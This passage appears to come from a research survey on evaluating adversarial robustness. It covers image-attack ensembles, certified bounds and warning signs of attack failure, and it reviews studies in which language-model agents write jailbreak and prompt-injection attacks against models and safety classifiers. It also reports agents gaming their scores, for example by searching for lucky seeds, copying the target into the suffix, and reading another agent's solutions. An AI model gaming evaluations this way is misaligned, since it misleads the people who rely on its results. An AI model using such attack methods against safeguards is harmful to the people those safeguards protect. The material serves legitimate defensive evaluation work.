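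Square Attack gives AutoAttack some protection against this, but it accounts for over half of AutoAttack's queries on images that survive. On the adversarially trained models in this comparison, those queries probably achieved little, and the ensembles could use theirs for more restarts of gradient attacks. This saving depends on already knowing that the model's gradients are useful. Scionis and colleagues could add gradient-free attacks to the pool, since the frontier needs only a distance for each image. However, the greedy program would select them only if gradient attacks failed on some of the construction models.

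## Language-model agents that write or adapt attacks

Every search described so far picks from a list of parts that someone drew up beforehand, which is why Adaptive AutoAttack couldn't rebuild one of the expert attacks on detectors. A language-model agent, which can edit and run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, could write the missing part itself. But nobody can list an agent's options in advance, so a guarantee like AutoAE's isn't possible.

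Most of these agents attack other language models. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in text, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. Text has no natural ε, so researchers usually limit the length of the added text or the computation spent on finding it. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attack works.

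Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, measured what the freedom to write code is worth. They gave a coding agent 30 rounds to improve a jailbreak program against GPT-4.1, with three levels of freedom:

| What the agent could change | Average success rate, rounds 18 to 30 | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new text templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

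Free editing did best on average, but its best round was only two points above the best round with templates, so an evaluator who keeps the strongest attack found would have gained little by moving from templates to free editing. The agents were also optimizing a score that combined success with variety, and Gautam and colleagues seem to have run each version once. Three other language models voted on whether each jailbreak had worked, which is less certain than checking an image classifier's label.

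### The Claudini loop

The most detailed test of attack-writing agents so far came in March 2026 from Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*. They studied white-box attacks that add a short suffix to a model's input to make the model produce a chosen target. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a suffix x and target tokens t₁ to t_T, the loss is

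L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | the input with x, then t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

The attacker wants this loss to be low, because a low loss means the model is likely to produce the target. PGD can't be applied directly, because tokens can't be changed in small steps. GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, then tests them.

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the algorithms that look for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. It repeated the following loop:

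1. Read the code and scores of the existing methods.
2. Propose a new variant.
3. Write it as a program.
4. Run it on a few training targets within a fixed amount of computation.
5. Study the result and choose what to try next.

The researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started gaming the score. They then tested the finished algorithms on targets the agent had not seen.

In the main experiment, the targets were ten random tokens, so an algorithm couldn't exploit their meaning. The agent had 100 rounds, divided among Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Panfilov and colleagues also collected 33 published methods, took the 25 best and tuned each on Qwen with 100 trials of Bayesian search, for a total of 2,500 trials. The lowest training loss from these methods was 1.41. Claude's sixth algorithm beat that, and its 82nd reached 0.116.

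### Held-out models and tasks

The advantage was smaller and less consistent on new targets. The table compares Claude's two best algorithms with the best older method for each model. Claude never worked on the last two models.

| Model | Best older method, untuned | Best older method, tuned | Claude, version 53 | Claude, version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
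| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (held out) | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (held out) | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Best average for a single method | 3.23 | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Claude's algorithms have the lowest average loss, but they clearly win on only one of the two held-out models. An untuned method from 2024 did best on the other. On Llama-2-7B, both of Claude's algorithms did slightly worse than plain GCG, which scored 4.15, even though version 53 was produced while the run was targeting this model. Picking the best older method for each model makes the older methods look better than they should, since an evaluator wouldn't know in advance which one to use. But the evaluator could run several of them as an ensemble.

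The algorithms also worked on a different task, attacking Meta-SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, Claude's version 63 succeeded on all 50 test cases and version 82 on 49 (98%), compared with 82% for the strongest tuned baseline. An earlier version of the paper reported 56% for the best baseline, so the size of the lead depends a lot on the comparison. Version 82 is the fairer example, because Panfilov and colleagues singled out version 63 partly for its results on this test.

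In a separate run, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that checks messages for unsafe content. The agent developed its algorithms on a single query. The best one then succeeded on 40% of 40 new queries, while four published attacks each succeeded on 10% or less.

Results also depended on the agent. On new targets for Qwen, Kimi K2.6's best algorithm reached a loss of 0.24, about the same as Claude's. GPT-5.5's best legitimate algorithm reached 2.10, and GLM-5.1's reached only 3.64, which is worse than tuning an old method.

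### Recombination, tuning and new ideas

Most of Claude's progress came from combining published methods. Version 6 combined ADC, which starts with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually settles on one, with LSGM, which scales down part of the gradient. On new Qwen targets, ADC alone had a loss of 8.62, or 5.24 after tuning. The combination reached 0.63 after Claude tuned it.

Claude also spent most of its rounds on tuning. At least 87 of the 124 versions from this run changed only the settings of an earlier version. Agents do something similar in other fields. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents improved on all 20 published baselines, mostly with familiar techniques such as adjusting learning rates and enlarging models.

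When tuning stopped helping, Claude added ways to escape dead ends, such as replacing some tokens at random after a period without improvement. Panfilov and colleagues consider these the main source of original ideas, but they did not produce the strongest attacks. The best version that used them had a training loss of 0.369, three times that of version 82, and a similar idea in the safeguard run also fell short of the record.

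Panfilov and colleagues say they saw nothing fundamentally new. They suggest that their set-up may partly explain this, because the agent could learn only from complete attack runs, while a human researcher would test half-finished ideas. They treat the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

The comparison also leaves out a search over combinations of attacks, since the Bayesian search could only tune one old method at a time. A program like Adaptive AutoAttack, with ADC and LSGM on its list of parts, might also have found version 6. So the experiment shows that an agent beats tuning on average, but not that it beats a search over combinations. The agent's practical advantage is that nobody has to make all the parts fit together beforehand.

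Agents also find ways to improve the score without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in the safeguard run, Claude began searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but the attack didn't work any better on new queries. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts by copying the target into its starting suffix. In another run, an agent noticed that Claude was using the same GPUs, looked up Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point.

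### AutoAdvExBench

Claudini gave its agent working code and a clear score. Breaking a published image defense also requires getting someone else's research code to run. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this whole task, using 75 defenses. Fifty-one are real implementations from 46 papers, which the researchers found by filtering more than 600,000 papers and discarding code they couldn't get to work. The other 24 are known defenses that Google had rewritten for a self-study course, so their code is short and clear.

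The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), and must return 1,000 altered images. Carlini and colleagues count a defense as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images. This makes success easy to check, but a defense that keeps more than half its accuracy against every attack within the budget can never count as broken. Good adversarial training can reach that level, and if the set includes such defenses, the highest possible score is below 100%.

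| Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows date from March 2025. The last two come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICML conference that July. No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared, and the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably score well above 37%.

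The March results show where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far on the 51 real defenses:

| Step | Defenses that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came before the attack had begun. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Better coding ability should fix this. Gradient masking was a different problem. When the gradients existed but didn't point in a useful direction, the agent never found the right fix, although backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) had been public since 2018.

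Some of these defenses have published breaks, which an agent might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this inflated the scores much, since even giving the agent the attack paper barely helped. That argument is weaker for newer agents, which can make better use of such a paper.

### Fixed attack sets for language models

Many designers of language-model defenses have tested them on a fixed collection of known attack texts. This is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, which computes a new adversarial example for every image and model. A defense can pass a fixed test by learning to recognize those particular texts.

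*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, so it had already failed before Panfilov and colleagues attacked it.

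Nasr and colleagues used existing kinds of attack: gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes, and human attackers. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, a choice that a fully automatic test would have to make without human judgment. On one group of cases, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time and the human attackers 100%. But more than 500 people entered the human competition, and their score counts a case as broken if any of them succeeded.

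### Automated search as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defense should have to withstand attacks from an automated research agent, and that if it can't, its robustness claims "are not credible". Nasr and colleagues argue more cautiously that passing an automated test is necessary but not sufficient for a claim of robustness, and that designers shouldn't build defenses to pass the test.

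Some designers now use language models to develop attacks on their own defenses. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defense that reduces the influence of untrusted text inside the model. The researchers, several of whom also worked on Claudini, had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds developing an attack against the defense, then ran the best version on 100 cases from each of two benchmarks. The attack needed about three times as much computation to reach 50% success against the defended model as against the undefended one.

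Their results also show why the choice of attack matters. On one of the benchmarks, the strongest black-box attack succeeded 10% of the time against the defended model and 97% against the undefended one. The white-box attack, given its full budget, reached 90% and 95%. The black-box result alone would greatly overstate the defense's strength against an attacker with the model's weights. It is also hard to say whether such a defense "survives", because it increases the resources an attack needs without stopping it. A minimum test therefore needs a stated budget.

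The most obvious objection to the proposal is the amount of computation it requires. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on another defense, notes that search attacks can need hundreds of runs of the target model for each task, plus calls to other language models. A small research group may not be able to run that many for every variant of a defense. But the agent's search need not take the largest share of the computation. Shilov and colleagues allowed 10¹⁷ operations per attack, so 50 rounds on six examples took at most 3 × 10¹⁹, not counting the agent itself. Running the finished attack on 200 cases and three models took up to twice that. Gautam and colleagues spent $116 on their two full searches. Nasr and colleagues say a defense isn't secure if a day on a cluster of GPUs can defeat it, so saving computation is a poor reason to skip the test.

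An agent's search for attacks is hard to reproduce. Four agents with the same task produced algorithms of very different quality, companies retire their models, and researchers sometimes had to intervene. A successful attack is still easy to reproduce because the agent leaves behind an ordinary program that others can run, and Panfilov and colleagues released theirs. A defense's survival is harder to reproduce, since another agent, or the same agent in another run, might have broken it. Shilov and colleagues made their results harder to game by fixing the test cases, the budget and the definition of success before the agent started, and by using the final test set only once. Others could adopt these rules, but an agent could still come up with different ideas each time it runs.

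Requiring a search for attacks also means that more people will produce working ones. Panfilov and colleagues reply that their algorithms are not much stronger than existing ones, need access to the model's gradients, and exploit weaknesses that exist whether or not anyone publishes them. The need for gradients does little to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download. AutoRISE doesn't need gradients at all, only ordinary access to a model through its developer's interface. A better reply is that designers can report how the search went and what success rate it reached without publishing the attack texts.

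The last objection is that a weak search can make a defense look good, just as a weak attack can. *APEX* (2026) tried an automated attack from *AutoDojo* (2026) on its own defense, but left it out of the reported stress tests because the search barely improved on the original attacks. The paper notes that a stronger search might do better. In *AgentDyn* (2026), hand-adapted attacks raised success rates on three recent models by only 0.6 to 2.1 points, which the paper takes as a sign that attacks are lagging behind, not that the models are secure. A rule that requires only some automated search would let designers count results like these as a pass.

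Unequal effort also makes comparisons between defenses unreliable. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not comparable across defenses because they used different attacks and benchmarks. Access can differ too. As *AutoDojo* points out, outsiders can't run white-box attacks on proprietary models, and some earlier searches had help from human experts or could see the defense's internal scores.

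Evaluators can compare models by holding the conditions equal and measuring the cost of a successful attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organization FAR.AI did this for four leading models in July 2026. It found general-purpose jailbreaks for two of them for under $300 each, and none for the other two below an estimated $14,000. A fixed test is still the simpler way to rank models, and an evaluator can run one alongside the search for attacks.

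However, equal computing budgets don't guarantee that every defense is attacked equally hard. Shilov and colleagues allowed the same computation for attacking each model, but the agent had developed the attack only against their own defense. A separate search against each of the other defenses might have broken them with less computation, so the factor of three is probably too low. A designer who searched harder against rival defenses would make the factor too high, and readers could detect this only if the designer published a record of each search.

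## How to tell whether the strongest attack found is strong enough

Under the same threat model and on the same images, a lower robust accuracy is closer to the truth, but it doesn't show how much lower a better attack could push it. Even agreement between attacks can mislead. On adversarially trained k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack and the one-second search by Yao and colleagues both gave figures more than 45 points too high. Evaluators therefore need evidence other than one more attack. They can try to prove that some images have no adversarial example, plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it, or check the attack's record for signs of failure.

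### Proving a lower bound

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change can make the model misclassify an image. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so together with an attack it gives a bracket:

certified accuracy ≤ RA ≤ RA_A.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for an adversarial example into a set of linear inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Most of a typical network is linear already. The main exception is the ReLU, a unit that outputs y = max(x, 0). If x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, these conditions reproduce the unit exactly:

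y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. If a standard solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions for the whole network, it has found an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is robust.

Tjeng and colleagues applied this to four MNIST networks of the same design, each with a different ℓ∞ budget. The solver reached a definite answer for every test image, so the robust accuracy in the third column is exact.

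| ε, as a share of the pixel range | Earlier certificate | Exact robust accuracy | PGD | PGD's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% | 9.76 |

In the last row, PGD and the earlier certificate establish only that robust accuracy is between 37.51% and 60.78%, which leaves 2,327 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The solver found adversarial examples for 976 of them and proved the other 1,351 robust. PGD had therefore missed 43% of the correctly classified images that an attacker could break. A stronger attack would probably have missed fewer, but we couldn't tell how many without knowing the exact robust accuracy.

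PGD was far more likely to miss an image if its nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Marro and Lombardi (2023) measured how much attacks overestimate this distance in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They ran a pool of seven simple attacks on 18 small networks, kept the nearest adversarial example found for each image, and used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to find the true smallest distance. The pool's average distance was 4.09% too high on MNIST and 2.21% too high on CIFAR-10. If every distance were 4.09% too high, a test at ε = 0.1 would miss only the images whose true distance was between about 0.096 and 0.1.

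That is encouraging for attack ensembles, but the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and Marro and Lombardi warn that the result may not hold for other data or defenses. They also left out 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples because the solver didn't reach an exact answer. Averages can also hide large misses. On 50 MNIST images in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018), attacks came close to the exact optimum on about 70% and were clearly off on the rest.

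When the solver runs out of time on some images, robust accuracy is known only to within a range. For one MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could only place it between 69.19% and 85.64%. An older verifier had certified 372 of the undecided images, which would raise the lower bound to 72.91%. Yet on a CIFAR-10 network with over 100,000 ReLUs, the solver timed out on 0.31% of images. Solving time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many could be either on or off within the perturbation budget, because each of those needs its own 0-or-1 variable.

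Newer verifiers are faster, but the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy is still wide for some networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) reports 62.0% certified accuracy against an upper bound of 63.5% on one small CIFAR-10 network, and 54.5% against 65.0% on another. The second gap could come from adversarial examples that the attack missed, robust inputs that the verifier failed to certify, or both.

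Certified accuracy can also be low because the verifier is weak. On two CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 limits, the method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) certified more than three times as many images as two older verifiers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a model trained to suit one proof technique can look less robust under another. Ranking models by certified accuracy can therefore be as misleading as ranking them by their accuracy under a weak attack.

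Attacks can also expose mistakes in verifiers. One published result certified 96 of 100 MNIST images, but *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports that PGD left only 92 unbroken. The verifier must have been wrong, since anyone can check an adversarial example. *SoundnessBench* (2024) extends this check to cases where attacks fail. Its networks contain planted adversarial examples that strong attacks don't find, so a verifier that certifies one of those images has made an error. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that verifier developers still use a version of it. The networks are artificial, but they prove that a model can withstand a set of strong attacks and still have adversarial examples within the budget.

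Even a correct proof may not cover the program that people run, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a sabotaged network with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Leading verifiers did not account for all such differences.

### Planting a weakness

Leaderboard models are mostly too large for exact verification. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that works on larger models. It changes the model so that every test image has a known adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds one. For each image, the test works like this:

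1. Draw random pictures well inside the permitted region, and others at a distance of exactly ε.
2. Run them all through every layer of the model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original and the inner pictures in one class and the outer pictures in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the original image.

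Every outer picture is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that fails has certainly missed one. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random pictures as the attack uses queries. If random guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, all of which had overstated robustness, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One of the defenses had a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had broken it before. Its original attack scored 4% on the test, so they looked at the code and found that the model's internal averages kept changing during the attack. After they froze the averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%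 and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

A second, inverted test for detectors requires the attack to find a picture that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both. The attack originally used to evaluate one detector scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

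The two evaluations that wrongly passed had different problems. In one, the attack worked, but its designers had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The modified model never makes a mistake on the original image, so the test could not detect this flaw. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

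The test can also show that a fairly strong attack can be improved. On one defense, robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples, PGD and APGD began to fail, while FAB still succeeded every time. An evaluator who had tried only APGD would have had a reason to keep looking for a stronger attack.

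The adversarial examples an attack has found remain valid even if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defenses also scored below 95%. Passing doesn't prove that an attack finds every natural adversarial example, since these may be harder to find than planted ones. The modified model has only two classes, so the DLR loss, which needs a third-highest logit, can't run on it unchanged, and MultiTargeted has only one wrong class to try. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well an attack chooses among wrong classes, and that choice made a large difference in several of the searches.

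### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack's own record can show that something went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six warning signs for gradient attacks and matched each with a remedy. (Pintor also led the work on FMN.)

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
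| Unstable loss | The loss varies by at least 10% among 100 very close pictures | Average over random draws |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that fails | Return the best picture |
| Unfinished run | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The picture fools the surrogate but not the real model | A better surrogate or loss |
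| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the picture freely | A different loss |

For an unfinished run, let L̂(i) be the lowest loss reached by step i, in an attack that tries to lower its loss. The test computes

D = |L̂(n) − L̂(n − 10)| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

and gives a warning if D is at least 1%. If the best loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole run and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, D is 0.2/4 = 5%, so the attack should continue.

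The lost successes came from a programming error. In all four of the most popular attack libraries, PGD returned its last picture instead of its best one.

Pintor and colleagues re-tested seven defenses on 100 images each, using the warnings to decide what to repair:

| Defense | Original attack | Better of two APGD attacks | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
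| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Voting networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector tested without PGD's sign step | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Detector that adds a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The repaired attack was much stronger than APGD on three defenses and about equal on the other four. This was not a blind test, because Pintor and colleagues picked defenses with evaluations they knew to be wrong, and other researchers had already published many of the repairs. Designing a new loss or surrogate still takes human judgement. But on k-winners-take-all, two warnings remained after the repairs had cut accuracy to 9%. They correctly suggested that a stronger attack was possible, since Tramèr and colleagues had already cut accuracy to almost zero on a model of the same type.

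The last warning sign is harder to interpret. It appeared on all six robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. For Stutz and colleagues' confidence-threshold defense, it appeared on all ten images tested, and AutoAttack had indeed greatly overstated that defense's robustness. But it also appeared on three or four of ten images for RST, an adversarially trained model on which AutoAttack and two other methods nearly agreed. Perhaps the unlimited attack got stuck far outside the permitted region, where an attack within the budget never goes.

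Even if none of the warnings appears, the attack may still have missed adversarial examples. The checks also need testing. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a quick check that detects gradient masking 92% of the time, but Talluri chose its threshold on the same 12 configurations that produced this figure. The check's main signal is an unusually large average gradient, so a model whose gradients are all zero, the plainest case of masking, would not trigger it.

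### Choosing the attack on the scored images

Automatic search raises a similar problem, because it may use the same images to choose an attack and to report robust accuracy. Suppose a program tries 64 attacks on 100 images, and each attack breaks half of all images on average. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the most successful one would, by chance, break around 60 of the 100. The program would then report 40% robust accuracy, although the same attack would leave about 50% on new images.

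It might seem that the program has treated the model unfairly, but on average it hasn't. All 60 adversarial examples are real. For any set of test images S, the lowest figure from any attack is still an upper bound on the true figure for S. If S is a random sample, the true figure for S is on average the model's robust accuracy over all such images. So

average of min over A of RA_A(S) ≥ average of RA(S) = RA.

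In the example, each of the 64 attacks breaks a different half of the images, so together they must break nearly all of the images. Even 40% therefore greatly overstates the model's robustness.

Selecting an attack on the same images used to score it biases claims about the attack. It gives a searched attack an unfair advantage over AutoAttack, and it can make the attack look more useful for other models than it is. In an extreme case, Claude searched for lucky random seeds, which improved the training score but didn't help on new queries. Held-out images, which Mao and colleagues used, and held-out models, which Scionis and colleagues used, guard against this bias. An evaluator who cares only about one model on one set of images can skip the held-out tests and keep every adversarial example the search found.

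### Comparing models after unequal searches

Suppose model A's true robust accuracy is 50% and model B's is 45%. A long search might measure A at 51%, while a short one measures B at 56%. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but they put the models in the wrong order. To prove that A is more robust, an evaluator would need a certified lower bound on A's robust accuracy that is higher than B's measured accuracy under attack. Without one, an evaluator who ranks the models has to assume that both measurements are too high by similar amounts.

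*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. The attacker controls a program that draws scenes, instead of altering pixels within ε, and searches for the scene on which a vision model makes its largest error. In one task, the model must mark which pixels belong to a chair, and 13 numbers determine the room, the camera and the objects.

They compared five training methods. Two draw scenes at random and differ only in the optimizer, Adam or Muon. Tilted training and CVaR also draw random scenes but give more weight to the hardest ones. Simple-PAT, their own method, searches for hard scenes during training. The table shows the largest error each search found on the chair task, averaged over five trained models per method. A higher number means a stronger attack or a less robust model.

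| Training method | Random sampling | DIRECT-L | CMA-ES | TuRBO | Best of six searches | Scenes from all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Adam | 0.505 | 1.03 | 4.13 | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.66 |
| Random, Muon | 0.567 | 0.010 | 4.52 | 4.44 | 4.71 | 4.78 |
| Tilted | 0.116 | 0.044 | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.21 |
| CVaR | 0.023 | 0.648 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 3.62 | 3.72 |
| Simple-PAT | 0.383 | 0.580 | 0.072 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 2.16 |

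CVaR ranks first by a wide margin under random sampling. Random training with Muon ranks first under DIRECT-L, which repeatedly divides the space of scenes into smaller boxes, but last under the strongest test. The searches were therefore not equally strong, even though each had a million queries per model.

A search can also be strong against most models and weak against one. CMA-ES, which samples scenes around the worst ones found so far, was among the best searches against the first four methods. Against Simple-PAT, the largest error it found was 0.072, while TuRBO found an error of 1.71. Simple-PAT uses a simpler version of CMA-ES to choose its training scenes, so its models may have learned to resist that kind of search. Tested with CMA-ES alone, Simple-PAT would have looked about 40 times as robust as tilted training, but under the strongest test it was 1.5 times as robust.

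The last column of the table comes from a simple check of whether the search was equally thorough against every model. Nugent and Deng tested each model on the worst scenes found against all the others. If the search has worked equally well on every model, these scenes should raise a model's error only slightly. They raised the error of tilted training by less than 1% and that of Simple-PAT by 22%, so the search had been less thorough against Simple-PAT. In an earlier version of the task, searching was harder because small changes to a scene could change its colors unpredictably. There the check raised Simple-PAT's error from 1.13 to 3.11, and Simple-PAT no longer beat tilted training.

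The same check would work for ordinary image attacks. If all the models face the same test images and the same ε, an adversarial example made for one model is a permitted input for every other. Testing it on another model takes one forward pass. If it fools that model on an image that had counted as robust, the attack on that model missed an adversarial example. Transferred examples are usually weaker than a direct attack, so finding no misses would be only mildly reassuring.

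Differences between training runs can obscure a ranking too. On another task, estimating the angles of a curved surface, the largest error was 44.3 degrees for one of five Simple-PAT models and between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees for the other four. Simple-PAT's advantage over three of the four other methods was not statistically significant until Nugent and Deng had trained 15 models.

Nugent and Deng also checked whether a longer search would have changed the outcome. Over the last quarter of the budget, the ratio between Simple-PAT and the next-best method changed by less than 1% on every task. This is good evidence that a somewhat longer search of the same kind would not reverse the ranking, but searching cannot prove that the worst case has been found. For any number of queries T, one can construct a model that makes no error on the first T scenes but a large error in a small region they all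 missed. Nugent and Deng therefore claim only that Simple-PAT does better under their evaluation procedure, not that they have found any model's true worst case.

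## What the search costs

An attack found by search can require computation at three stages. Attacking a model with the finished attack takes computation, and so does trying out candidates before choosing one. Some methods also run a whole pool of attacks on reference models in advance, then choose among the recorded results. Papers often compare only the computation needed to run the finished attack, which leaves out most of what the researchers used.

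| Method | Preparation | Search | Running the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | None | None | Up to about 9,750 queries per image |
| Composite Adversarial Attacks | None | 3 GPU-days | 800 gradient evaluations per image |
| Adaptive AutoAttack on ULAT | None | 761 minutes | 226 minutes |
| AutoAE, ℓ∞ | About half the GPU hours of Composite Adversarial Attacks | Arithmetic only | 633 steps per image |
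| Ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, ℓ∞ | About a billion queries | Arithmetic only | 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image |

### Why the units don't convert

A gradient evaluation takes one forward and one backward pass, so it counts as two queries. Square Attack makes only forward passes, so 5,000 of its queries include no gradient evaluations. The number of steps is an even less reliable measure of compute, since one step of MultiTargeted can take nine gradient evaluations.

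The time per query can also vary widely between models. When Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack, accuracy fell to similar levels on ULAT (62.80%) and on adversarially trained k-winners-take-all (64.91%). AutoAttack uses nearly all its queries on images it fails to break, so it must have made a similar number on both models. But it took 818 minutes on ULAT and 157 on k-winners-take-all, presumably because ULAT is a much larger network.

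Search times, whether in minutes or GPU-days, also depend on the hardware. Yao and colleagues used a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, while Scionis and colleagues used an H100, a far more powerful data-center chip. Times are therefore comparable only within one paper, on the same model and the same GPU.

### "6× faster than AutoAttack"

Mao and colleagues say in their abstract that their method is six times faster than AutoAttack. This matches the ratio of gradient evaluations they list, 4,850 for AutoAttack and 800 for their best ℓ∞ chain. They don't explain how they counted either number, but 800 fits counting nine gradient evaluations for each MultiTargeted step: (50 + 25) × 9 + 125.

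AutoAttack's figure of 4,850 gradient evaluations is harder to explain, because its published schedule has only 1,900 gradient steps. The rest probably comes from Square Attack. An image that survives all four attacks takes about 9,750 queries. At two queries per gradient evaluation, that equals 4,875, close to the published number. If this is right, the factor of six applies to images that survive all four attacks.

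The ratio is smaller for an average image, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has broken it. Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 5,074 queries per image for AutoAttack on an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 51.0% robust accuracy. The chain's 800 gradient evaluations count as 1,600 queries, so it uses about a third as many queries as AutoAttack if it runs in full on every image. The extra runs in the released script would raise the chain's total to 2,300 queries, nearly half of AutoAttack's. The chain would use fewer queries if it also skipped broken images.

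These ratios exclude the search, which took 3 GPU-days with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization each took 5 GPU-days and found weaker chains. Random search took eight hours for 100 chains, or about five minutes per chain, compared with ten for NSGA-II. NSGA-II probably spent longer on each chain because it breeds from the strongest ones so far, which tend to use more steps. A heavier penalty on steps might have made both the search and the chain it found faster.

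### Search time in minutes

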